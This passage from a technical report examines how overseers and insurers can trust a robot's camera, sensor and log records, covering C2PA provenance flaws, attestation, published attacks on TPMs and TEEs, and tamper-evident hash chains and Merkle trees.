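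This kind of mistake can happen in more ways on a robot than in a photographer's camera. A robot's vision software may stitch several frames into one view, fill in a missing frame from the previous one, or replay stored footage for a test. If the signing function comes after that software, it can sign yesterday's picture of bay B as today's without anyone intending to deceive. An overseer needs to know which functions can supply an image for signing, and whether the manifest distinguishes a fresh frame from a composite.

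Nikon reacted much faster than it had in 2011. On 5 September, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduced the company's suspension notice, which confirmed an unspecified issue. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* printed in full a later email to registered users. In that email, Nikon said it had confirmed the fault on 4 September and would invalidate all certificates issued between the launch and the suspension. It also told users that the credentials on their pictures no longer counted as proof of provenance.

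Honest photographers lost their proof of authenticity along with Horshack, because the certificates could not distinguish genuine pictures from forged ones. The service had run for little more than a week, so probably few people lost much. If a robot manufacturer discovered a similar fault after three years, the same remedy would discredit three years of footage from the whole fleet, including footage that the overseer or an injured worker needed.

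Nikon has taken far longer to repair the service than it took to suspend it. The service was still off on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). The October change list in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) covers overexposed photos and lens problems but lists no correction to the C2PA function.

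### Revoked certificates that still pass

After Nikon suspended the service, a Z6 III that already had a certificate could still sign photographs, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*. The certificate was removed only when the owner connected the camera to Nikon's online service. An owner could therefore keep signing by staying offline, and the operator of a robot could do the same.

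Revocation is supposed to deal with that case, since it works on the validator's side and doesn't need the camera's cooperation. But public validators kept accepting Horshack's forgeries. The C2PA software kit could check whether an issuer had revoked a certificate, but the available tools did not run that check by default. When Horshack forced the check, the forged pictures failed. Horshack then asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to make the check the default. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* likewise reports that Nikon could not close this gap itself.

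The gap originates in the standard. Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA makes revocation checks optional out of concern for privacy. A validator that does check must use the Online Certificate Status Protocol, which queries a server about a particular certificate, so the server can learn whose pictures someone is examining. C2PA forbids the main alternative, a list of all revoked certificates that the validator downloads and searches locally. They argue that such lists protect privacy much better because no outsider learns which certificate the validator looked up. If they are right, C2PA has given up security and still provides less privacy than it could.

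More than six months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's validator reported the signature on a forged picture from Horshack's camera as valid, while another conforming validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation to the user.

They date that revocation to November 2025, whereas PetaPixel described it as done in September and reported that forced checks were already failing. Nikon's email gives no date. Nikon may have revoked the certificates in stages, which would fit both accounts. The difference matters little for the Z6 III, but a court deciding whether an insurer should have rejected a robot's footage in October would need the exact date.

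An insurer has more control over how a picture is checked than a newspaper reader who uploads it to a public website. It can choose its validator, insist on a revocation check, and refuse to rely on the file if the check gets no answer. It should also repeat the check before paying a claim, because the issuer may revoke a certificate weeks after the picture first passed. But the insurer still depends on someone else to revoke the certificate. For a robot's camera, that is likely to be the manufacturer or a company working for it, and a public revocation would amount to admitting a fault in the product.

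### Dates, places and expiry

Golaszewski and colleagues, who include a researcher from the US National Security Agency, published their analysis in April 2026 and revised it in June. Besides testing validators, they modelled C2PA's core protocols mathematically and examined whether the camera and the validator must end up agreeing on what happened. In their abstract, they call this the first formal-methods analysis of these protocols.

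A validator may display a different time from the camera's. The camera signs the claim, and the timestamp authority then signs a hash of the camera's signature, *H(s)*, together with the time *t*. The result is the timestamp *τ* = Sign(*sk*ₐ, (*H(s)*, *t*)), where *sk*ₐ is the authority's own key. Because *s* does not depend on *τ*, someone can replace *τ* with a different timestamp and the camera's signature will remain valid. Golaszewski and colleagues did this to a picture, and validators displayed the altered date without warning that it might not be the original.

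Because the camera's signature does not cover the separate timestamp, an operator could replay Monday's picture of crate 17 with Tuesday's date. The proposed fix is to put evidence of the time into an assertion, so that the camera's signature covers it. Until C2PA adopts that, an overseer should treat the separate timestamp as evidence only that the signature existed by a certain time, and look elsewhere for evidence of when the camera took the picture.

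The exclusion range causes a similar problem with location. It lets photographers remove private details, such as the location, after taking a picture. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores the GPS position there. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in a Pixel picture, and Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, displayed the false location without reporting an error. They propose protecting the whole file and using additional signatures for permitted removals. A delivery robot's owner might have good privacy reasons for removing a customer's address, but an overseer must at least be able to see that someone removed or changed it.

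Genuine photographs can also pass validation at first and fail it later. One from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Disputes over robot accidents can last at least that long. An insurer can reduce the risk by validating each file on receipt and keeping a dated record of the result.

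Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA keeps neither of its two promises and meets none of three further goals they consider essential: agreement on the time, agreement among validators, and protection of the whole file. C2PA never promised those three goals, and it fails to keep its own two promises largely because revocation checks are missing. An attacker can exploit that gap only with a compromised key or a camera like Horshack's, but the Z6 III shows that this condition is realistic, and altering dates and locations required no compromised camera. The paper's advice not to rely on C2PA yet for legal evidence seems sound for a record whose date or place is in dispute.

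### What C2PA has changed

C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the analysis. It had already adopted some of the suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification in January 2026, three months before the analysis came out. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

A study from Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, is also cautious. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence provenance. They call for secure enclaves (protected areas in a device's hardware) and for prompt updates to the lists of trusted signers after an incident. They are more optimistic about the standard as a whole than Golaszewski and colleagues. They recommend combining a securely signed manifest with an invisible watermark in the image,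 so that a validator can recover the manifest if someone strips it from the file.

The C2PA conformance programme certifies products. Young and colleagues write that since version 2.3 it has defined and enforced security levels for signing certificates, so a validator can distinguish a well-protected camera from a weak one. The programme also keeps a public register of approved products and certificate issuers. Golaszewski and colleagues, who studied version 0.1 of the programme in detail, object that it relies largely on companies' reports about themselves and that nobody examines the source code.

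These descriptions are partly about different products. The security levels apply to whatever signs the picture, but much of the criticism is about validators, for which Golaszewski and colleagues found no security requirements. A high security level could make key theft less likely, but it would not make a validator check for revocation. It would prevent another failure like the Z6 III's only if the assessors examined which images the camera can be made to sign. Young and colleagues themselves urge C2PA to ensure that certificates accurately reflect a device's security, which self-reporting alone cannot guarantee.

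An insurer choosing a camera for bay B could ask for a high security level, an individual key and a written list of the functions that can send images for signing. The insurer may have fewer products to choose from than the publicity around C2PA suggests, because robots mostly record video and, as of December 2026, Sony's camera service supports only still images.

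## Secure hardware and software attestation

A camera or scale with its own key is only as trustworthy as the storage that holds the key and the software that can use the key. Secure hardware protects the key, and attestation identifies the software through a statement, signed by the hardware, of what it is running. Both depend on a root of trust, a component that an overseer has to assume works correctly because no lower-level component can check it.

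### Where the signing key can live

If the crate robot signs its own log of the trip from bay A to bay B, the cheapest place to keep the private key is ordinary memory, such as a file on the robot's disk. This protects the key from an outsider who can reach only the network, but not from the operator, who can copy the file, or from malicious software with permission to read it. Whoever installed the key, usually the operator or the manufacturer, may also have kept a copy. A certificate can't rule out such a copy, because it shows only that the issuer accepted the key as the robot's.

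A secure element is a separate chip, like the one in a bank card, that stores keys and signs data on request. It can generate the key pair itself and release only the public key, so nobody has to handle the private one. Malicious software on the robot can't copy the private key, but it can make the chip sign false data while it is in control. The overseer has to trust that the chip's manufacturer built it as described, and that the robot's manufacturer read the public key from the right chip before issuing the certificate.

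A TPM also keeps keys in hardware, and it has registers that record which software the machine has started. It can be set to use a key only when those registers hold approved values, so a robot with an altered operating system might be unable to sign. The TPM's manufacturer normally certifies a built-in endorsement key. The TPM then creates other keys for signing statements, and a certificate issuer checks the endorsement key before certifying these keys. Some TPMs are separate chips, while others, called firmware TPMs, are programs in a protected part of the main processor, which saves a component but exposes the keys to any weakness in that processor.

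A TEE protects a whole program as well as its key. The program could check that a weight is within the scale's range before signing it, and the robot's operating system could not interfere. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes the purpose of a TEE as separating the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. On the robot, these could be the operator, the processor's vendor and the insurer. This arrangement requires a great deal of trust in the vendor. The vendor certifies the key that signs attestations, and it knows either that key or the secret from which the processor derives it (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026). A dishonest vendor, or someone who stole its records, could therefore sign false attestations for any of its processors.

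A physical unclonable function lets a device derive its key whenever it needs it instead of storing it. The key comes from tiny manufacturing differences, such as whether each cell of a memory chip tends to start as a 0 or a 1. These measurements vary slightly with temperature and age, so the chip stores correction data. Suppose five cells read *r* = 10110 at the factory, and the chip encodes a key bit of 1 as *c* = 11111. It stores *w* = *r* ⊕ *c* = 01001, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ. Years later, one cell has flipped and the chip reads *r*′ = 10010. It computes *r*′ ⊕ *w* = 11011 and takes the majority, which recovers the key bit of 1. Real designs use better codes and many more cells.

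A thief who opens the chip while it is off finds no stored key. The key does exist while the chip is signing, however, and "unclonable" is an overstatement, since Helfmeier and colleagues physically cloned one memory-based function in 2013. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at a company that relies on TEEs, describes a four-year research programme to build a signing chip of this kind. With an unclonable function, nobody has to be trusted to install a key, but somebody must still be trusted to read the chip's public key at the factory and certify it.

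A certificate from the chip's manufacturer establishes only that the chip is genuine. The overseer also needs a statement that the chip is installed in this particular robot. That statement usually comes from the robot's manufacturer, which has an interest in the outcome if there is a dispute over a faulty gripper.

### Measured boot

Protecting the key leaves open which software uses it. A robot starts in stages, and each stage loads the next. On the crate robot, a small program called the bootloader loads the operating system, which loads the control program that plans the robot's movements. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM combines it with the value already in a register:

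*R*(new) = *H*( *R*(old) ‖ *H*(code) )

The sign ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Software can extend the register in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice, and only a restart returns it to zero. For the bootloader *B*, the operating system *O* and the control program *P*, starting from *R*₀ = 0, the updates are:

- *R*₁ = *H*(*R*₀ ‖ *H*(*B*))
- *R*₂ = *H*(*R*₁ ‖ *H*(*O*))
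- *R*₃ = *H*(*R*₂ ‖ *H*(*P*))

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy version with two-digit numbers. It joins the old register value and the code's fingerprint into one four-digit number, divides that by 97 and keeps the remainder. If the register holds 41 and the operating system's fingerprint is 27, the joined number is 4127 and the remainder is 53.

| Stage | Approved fingerprint | Register | Fingerprint with a changed operating system | Register |
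|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 00 | – | 00 |
| Bootloader | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Operating system | 27 | 53 | 72 | 01 |
| Control program | 63 | 28 | 63 | 66 |

The control program has the same fingerprint in both runs, but the register ends at 66 instead of 28 because each later value depends on the earlier ones. If a changed operating system loaded a different control program and still reported the approved fingerprint, 63, the register would still end at 66, because the bootloader measured the operating system before it ran.

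The toy hash is too weak for real use because anyone could work out that a control program with the fingerprint 25 would bring the register back to 28 despite the changed operating system. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating value.

The bootloader must also be measured, and a short program in the processor's permanent memory does this. That program is the root of trust for the whole sequence. Nobody can change it after manufacture, which makes it hard to tamper with but also makes any flaw in it serious, because even the manufacturer can't fix it.

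Measured boot records a change to software but doesn't prevent the changed software from running. Secure boot prevents each boot stage from loading code that lacks a valid signature. A robot can use both, but the measurements are more useful to an overseer because they remain as evidence if the signature check fails.

### Asking the robot what it is running

The overseer still has to obtain *R*₃ without trusting the software that delivers it. In remote attestation, the exchange between an insurer and the crate robot would go as follows:

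1. The insurer picks a random number *n*, the challenge, and sends it to the robot.
2. The robot's TPM signs the register together with the challenge: *q* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*R*₃ ‖ *n*)).
3. The robot returns *R*₃, *q*, the TPM's certificate and a list of the fingerprints it measured while starting.
4. The insurer checks the certificate, then the signature, and confirms that the reply covers its own *n*.
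5. It repeats the hash calculation from the list, confirms that the result is *R*₃, and compares each fingerprint with a list of approved software.

The random number stops the robot from replaying a reply it stored before someone changed its operating system. The list of fingerprints needs no separate protection, because a false entry would produce a different *R*₃. The insurer can also use the list to see which stage changed, which it could not determine from the final register value alone.

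A reply to a challenge shows what software the robot is running when it replies, which may differ from what it was running when a disputed event happened. If crate 17 falls at 14:02 and the insurer sends its first challenge three weeks later, the insurer learns only what the robot is running by then. TPMs partly solve this problem because their signed replies include a count of restarts. If the insurer challenges the robot every morning and evening, and both replies on the day of the accident show the approved register value and the same count, then the robot did not restart in between, and the software that started that morning was approved.

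Server TEEs follow a similar procedure. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the version in AMD's server processors. A protected virtual machine (a complete simulated computer) requests a report from a separate security processor on the same chip. The report contains the virtual machine's configuration, a measurement of its initial memory, and the firmware version. The security processor signs the report with a key unique to the chip, and the customer checks the signature against certificates that lead back to AMD's root key.

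An attestation report can also link the software to the readings it signs. The protected program generates a new key pair, and the signed report includes *H(pk)*, the hash of the public key *pk*. An overseer who has verified the report knows that the approved program generated the matching private key, and can then check thousands of readings against *pk* without requesting another attestation. If the program later leaks the private key, a valid signature no longer shows that the program signed the reading.

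### What a valid attestation leaves open

Attestation can confirm that a device runs approved code, but that code can still produce false records. A program that marks a crate as delivered when its planned route ends would pass every check above, even if the crate fell halfway. Nikon's Z6 III was running genuine Nikon firmware when it signed an image it had not taken, so it would have passed attestation. Attestation also measures code only when it starts, so an attacker who exploits a bug to take over a running program may leave the measured value unchanged.

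An approved hash is informative only if somebody has examined the code behind it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* criticises Google's cloud service for not publishing the source code of the firmware that starts its protected virtual machines. Google publishes the firmware itself and signs its measurements, but outsiders can't rebuild the same file from source to compare. A customer can confirm that it is running the firmware Google intended without knowing what that firmware does. An insurer that received only a list of approved hashes from a robot manufacturer would be in the same position.

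Measurements can also omit something that affects the program. Shen and Qin cite work by Takekoshi and colleagues, who found that the boot attestation of protected virtual machines left out some configuration tables supplied by the host machine. A malicious host could use those tables to run its own code inside the virtual machine, and the attestation would still look correct.

Sensors have a wider version of this problem, since each one may be a small computer with its own firmware. In June 2026 Hallyburton and Pajic, in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), examined the firmware of lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and which many robots and vehicles use to detect obstacles. They identify three gaps in the usual checks:

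- The vehicle's main computer typically verifies its own software as it starts, but the sensor may have no secure boot or signature check. If the sensor doesn't attest to its firmware, the main computer has to accept its data on trust.
- A signature protects firmware only from the moment somebody signs it. A compromised supplier can insert malicious code earlier, and a thief with the signing key can sign malicious code later.
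- The signature typically covers the main firmware file but not the calibration tables, configuration settings and maintenance functions that also affect the output.

The scale in bay B illustrates the last gap. It divides its raw reading of 42,400 by a calibration factor of 200 and reports 212 kilograms. If the factor were 214, an unmodified and correctly signed program would report 198 kilograms.

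Hallyburton and Pajic recommend that sensors attest to their code at runtime, and note that this is not yet standard. Attestation by the sensor would address missing checks, and it could cover calibration tables if designers included them in the measurement. It would not detect malicious code that a supplier inserted before signing, because that code's fingerprint would be on the approved list. Hallyburton and Pajic don't report how many products have each of these gaps.

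No attestation shows that the input was real, since a lidar with perfect firmware still measures whatever light reaches it.

### Keys extracted from security chips

All of this assumes that the attestation key stays secret, but researchers have extracted such keys from several kinds of hardware. Sakurai cites TPM-Fail, an attack on TPMs published in 2019 that required no physical access. Moghimi, Sunar, Eisenbarth and Heninger recovered signing keys from Intel's firmware TPM and from a separate TPM chip made by STMicroelectronics, without special equipment. With software access to the machine, they recovered the Intel key in 4 to 20 minutes, and over a fast network they recovered a server's key in about five hours. The STMicroelectronics chip had passed a Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4+, two levels above the rating of Canon's old system. Both companies released corrected firmware.

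*faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker with two to three hours of physical access and about $200 of equipment could obtain the secrets stored in AMD's firmware TPM. Shen and Qin describe a related 2021 attack in which Buhren and colleagues obtained attestation secrets from AMD's security processor across the first three generations of its Zen design.

Secure elements have resisted attacks better, though not perfectly. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab extracted a private signing key from the Infineon chip inside a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to their accounts. He used equipment worth about €11,000 to take a few minutes of measurements on the opened device, then computed the key elsewhere. The weakness was in Infineon's cryptographic software and had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations.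 Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, replaced that software in newer devices but could not update the ones already sold.

Stealing a YubiKey, opening it and returning it unnoticed is very hard for someone who wants to log in to a stranger's account, but an operator that wants the cryptographic key from its own robot has none of these difficulties.

### The 2025 attacks on server TEEs

Three attacks disclosed in autumn 2025 target the most widely used server TEEs. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. In each attack, researchers fitted an inexpensive circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory.

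| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware affected | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX servers with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with newer DDR5 memory |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | Physical access to the motherboard and control of the host's software | Physical access to the server | Physical access and a modified operating system |
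| Result | Access to protected memory | Extraction of an SGX attestation key | Extraction of Intel attestation keys, and of signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

The Battering RAM team included researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Team members had already broken AMD's protection in 2024 with BadRAM, which used $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but Battering RAM works despite them.

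Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the other two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they could build their equipment from second-hand electronics. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, contrasts the cost of the team's equipment with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for comparable equipment. The team obtained Intel's key from a machine whose attestation status was fully trusted and up to date, so requiring the latest updates would not have protected an overseer.

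A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen reading, because a forger can use it to certify software that isn't running in a TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail team made an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements that passed verification at the highest trust level. Chuang and colleagues also passed off an attestation from another computer's NVIDIA graphics processor as their own. Both teams showed consequences for blockchain networks that relied on TEEs to let strangers take part.

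These attacks needn't leave evidence of tampering, which may be their worst feature for a measurement chain. KU Leuven states that someone with access to the motherboard can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. A forged attestation would then look exactly like a genuine one, and inspecting the server afterwards might reveal nothing.

### Responses from Intel and AMD

Neither Intel nor AMD treated the attacks as faults it had to repair. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning that Intel never promised protection against them. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which credits the Battering RAM researchers, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) give the same reason for planning no mitigations.

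Intel probably could not have repaired existing processors. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says that microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor, can't change how the chip encrypts memory. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Server versions protect up to a terabyte, but Intel gave up some of the older safeguards to reach that size. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

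Vendors sometimes respond to attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) concerns another attack that requires physical access. AMD placed the attack outside its threat model but still released updates for several generations of server processors, with most of the updates coming before the notice.

Other attacks from 2026 need no physical access, and the technology is supposed to withstand them. Shen and Qin used only software to extract the root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker must control the host machine and its firmware, as a cloud provider does.

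AMD designed its attestation keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret *s*₂₅₅ and computes each lower value by hashing the one above it (*s*ᵢ₋₁ = *H*(*s*ᵢ)). Firmware version 10 receives *s*₁₀ and derives its signing key from it. It can compute *s*₉ but not *s*₁₁, because nobody can feasibly reverse the hash, so an attacker who breaks version 10 can't sign as version 11. But anyone who has *s*₂₅₅ can compute the key for every version. Shen and Qin obtained it, so they could produce a valid report for any firmware version, including versions with every known flaw corrected.

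AMD replied in April that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. The flaw dates from 2021 and is in the permanent boot program, which AMD can't change on existing chips. AMD had used versioned keys to protect attestation from the flaw, but Shen and Qin defeated that protection. An overseer probably shouldn't rely on an attestation from a Milan processor unless it also trusts whoever controls the machine.

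Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, likewise forged SEV-SNP attestation reports with a software attack that misdirected traffic between parts of the processor. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a similar flaw in some of its Zen 5 products and lists firmware updates, so at least part of the problem can be fixed.

### Why a robot is harder to protect than a data centre

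Intel's and AMD's position is reasonable for a large data centre with guards, cameras and biometric locks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that an intruder would have to get equipment past the guards, install it on a running server and retrieve the results, and that several people would probably know about it. There might therefore be witnesses even if the attack left no trace in the machine. KU Leuven notes that maintenance staff could provide the necessary access, so the protection isn't absolute.

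An ordinary attestation covers the processor and its software but doesn't identify the building, so a server in a basement can produce one that looks the same. Several groups have therefore proposed adding proof of who holds the machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a statement in which a named owner signs the identifier of a particular Intel machine. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced the first version of a tool for producing these statements. So far, the tool extracts the identifiers.

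Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for the machine's unique chip number, and a verifier checks that this number matches the one in the attestation. An attacker who extracts a key from another machine fails the check, because the vendor's certificate ties that key to a different chip number. The organisation can also revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for the vendor. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) relies on a TPM that the data centre's operator certifies, and Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds for that approach.

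These proposals help when the organisation holding the machine has no stake in what the machine reports. Sakurai's threat model assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's own machines. An ownership certificate for the crate robot would show the insurer that the operator has the robot. The insurer already knew this, and wanted secure hardware because of it. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in the services they attacked, which used TEEs to avoid trusting whoever ran the server, even though the TEEs relied on that party for physical security.

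A robot's operator can spend a weekend tampering with it in a workshop, unobserved. The operator can practise on a spare unit and, if an attempt destroys a robot, report a breakdown. The operator also has more to gain from tampering than a cloud provider, which could lose far more from one exposed theft of customer data than the data are worth. An operator facing a large claim over an injured worker may need to forge only one record.

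The costs in the table apply to particular server processors and don't transfer directly to robots, many of which use smaller chips with different TEEs. But a different chip isn't safer just because nobody has published an attack on it. The insurer should ask whether the vendor's threat model includes attacks by the device's owner, since those are the insurer's concern. The threat model for SensorGuard-RV, the protected accelerometer design, also excludes physical attacks.

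### Enclosures that erase the key

Some hardware is designed to resist a hostile owner. A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the circuits with sensors, often a fine mesh of conductors, and erases the keys if someone cuts the mesh or opens the case. Banks use such devices to protect the keys used in card payments. Records signed before the erasure remain verifiable, but the device can't sign new ones until someone installs and certifies another key.

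The US standard FIPS 140-3, which NIST maintains for cryptographic equipment, distinguishes four levels of physical protection:

| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering, for example from seals or coatings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases secrets when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

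If the operator keeps the device, level 2 helps only when an inspector checks the seals. Levels 3 and 4 protect the device between inspections, but they are hard to use on a mobile robot. The mesh needs power even when the robot is off, so a flat backup battery can erase the keys, and the designer has to make the sensors tolerate vibration, cold and collisions. An operator that wants to stop the signed record can also trigger the erasure deliberately and blame a collision with a forklift. The overseer would see that signing had stopped, which is better than a forged record, but might not be able to prove why.

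The level on a Common Criteria certificate describes how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how strong it is. Evaluators judge the product against the manufacturer's own statement of what it protects and from whom, so a product whose statement excludes physical attacks could earn a high level without resisting any. Certificates for bank-card chips often include a separate test against attackers with a high level of skill and resources, and for a robot this result is more useful than the overall level. Evaluators can still miss a flaw, as they did with Infineon's chips.

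Certification also covers only the certified device. If the crate robot's recorder meets level 4 but its wheel encoders connect to it through an ordinary cable, the enclosure protects the key, but anyone with access to the robot can tamper with the cable. An insurer with a limited budget might do better to use the strongest enclosure for its own scale and camera in bay B, with the sensors and signing circuits in the same housing, and to send someone to inspect them regularly.

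## Logs that show deletion and alteration

A log can be missing an important entry even if the recorder's key is well protected. Suppose the crate robot signs an entry for each event: it lifts crate 17 at 14:01, its accelerometer registers a hard jolt at 14:02, and it lowers the crate at 14:03. If each signature covers only its own entry, the operator can delete the jolt entry and hand over the other two. Their signatures are still valid, and neither entry refers to the missing one.

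### From counters to hash chains

If someone deleted entry 502, a counter would show that it was missing but not what it contained. The operator could blame a write error, and anyone who later obtained the signing key could forge a harmless entry to fill the gap.

A hash chain also protects the content of earlier entries. It works like the TPM's register in measured boot. Starting from a fixed value *y*₀, the recorder computes for each new entry *D*ₙ

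*y*ₙ = *H*(*y*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *D*ₙ)

and stores *y*ₙ with the entry. The value *y*₅₀₃ depends on *y*₅₀₂, which depends on the jolt. If the insurer received *y*₅₀₃ at 14:03, the operator can't remove, replace or reorder any of the first 503 entries without producing a different value. One signature on the latest value also covers the whole history up to that point.

As with a single hash, this works only if somebody else holds a recent value. Otherwise the recorder needs a secret that the operator can't use.

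### Keys that the recorder erases

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, used a secret that changes with every entry. They considered a machine that an attacker might one day take over, such as an electronic wallet, and a trusted machine that it contacts only occasionally, such as a bank's computer. The two share a starting key *A*₀. For each entry, the recorder does the following:

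1. It adds the entry to the hash chain, which gives *y*ₙ.
2. It computes a tag, *Z*ₙ = MAC(*A*ₙ, *y*ₙ), and stores it with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, *A*ₙ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ₙ).
4. It erases *A*ₙ.

An attacker who takes over after entry 502 finds the key *A*₅₀₃ and can compute all later keys from it. The attacker can't compute *A*₅₀₂, because reversing the hash is infeasible, and so can't make a valid tag for an altered entry 502. The trusted machine kept the initial key, *A*₀, so it can compute every key and check every tag. The design also encrypts each entry with a key derived from *A*ₙ and the entry's type. The trusted machine can therefore let an inspector read only the collision entries, for example, without letting the inspector change them.

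When the log ends, the recorder writes a closing entry and erases the last key. After that, an attacker can't add entries or make the log appear to have ended earlier. A file without a closing entry ended abnormally, but the cause could be a flat battery or a deletion.

Entries written after a takeover have no protection. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a careful attacker might log a fake break-in hours after the real one. The tags in this design, like other shared-key tags, are also weak evidence in court. In a 2006 message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey credited Jason Holt with a more practical version that uses digital signatures.

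In this design, the operator is harder to defend against than the attacker, because the operator has had the robot since the first day. If the operator ever saw the first key, *A*₀, it can compute every later key and rewrite the whole log. Key erasure therefore helps against the operator only if secure hardware generates *A*₀ and never reveals it.

Schneier and Kelsey also describe how two machines can help protect each other's logs. The machines exchange their latest chain values, and each writes the other's value into its own log. If the robot and the insurer's scale did this at 14:03, the operator could no longer rewrite the robot's earlier entries without contradicting the scale's log.

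### Merkle trees

Checking one old entry in a hash chain takes a lot of data. To connect entry 502 to the latest value, an overseer has to recompute every hash in between. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. For four records with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the tree is:

- *h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂)
- *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)
- *R* = *H*(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)

The last value, *R*, is the root. Suppose the insurer already holds *R* and wants to check record 3. The operator sends the record together with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The insurer hashes the record to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and then combines *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄. If the result is *R*, record 3 was in the tree. The operator does not have to disclose the other three records for this check.

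The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of records adds one level. A tree of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) records has 20 levels, so a proof for any record takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A scale that makes one record a second would fill this tree in about twelve days. In a hash chain of the same length, checking the oldest record would take more than a million hashes, or about 34 megabytes.

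Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, report a similar difference for a log of 80 million events. Their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

### Logs that outsiders can check

Crosby and Wallach also dropped the assumption that the logging machine, which writes and signs the entire log, can be trusted at the start. After each event, the machine must sign a new root that covers all events so far. Whoever submitted the event passes this root to auditors, who can demand proof that a particular event is in the log and proof that a newer root extends an older one.

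*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example of a consistency proof. An auditor holds the root *k* of a log with four records. The log grows to seven records and publishes a new root *R*, along with a single hash *l* that covers records five to seven. The auditor computes *H*(*k* ‖ *l*) and compares the result with *R*. If someone had altered one of the first four records, that half of the tree would no longer hash to *k*, and the comparison would fail. Other sizes need a few more hashes, but a log that has grown to *n* records needs at most log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one. For 1,048,576 records, that is 21 hashes.

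An insurer also needs to know whether the operator has handed over every relevant entry. For this, Crosby and Wallach attach a summary to each point in the tree, such as the highest value among the records below it. If the insurer asked for all jolts above a certain strength, the operator would have to return the matching entries and, for each branch it left out, a summary showing that the branch contained none. The operator could also use such summaries to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. The method works only if the robot recorded the strength of each jolt correctly.

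Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when it did not have to compute the signatures itself. That is fast enough for a warehouse's event log, but the design detects tampering only if somebody audits the log. An operator who knows that nobody will ever audit a particular root can tamper with the entries it covers.

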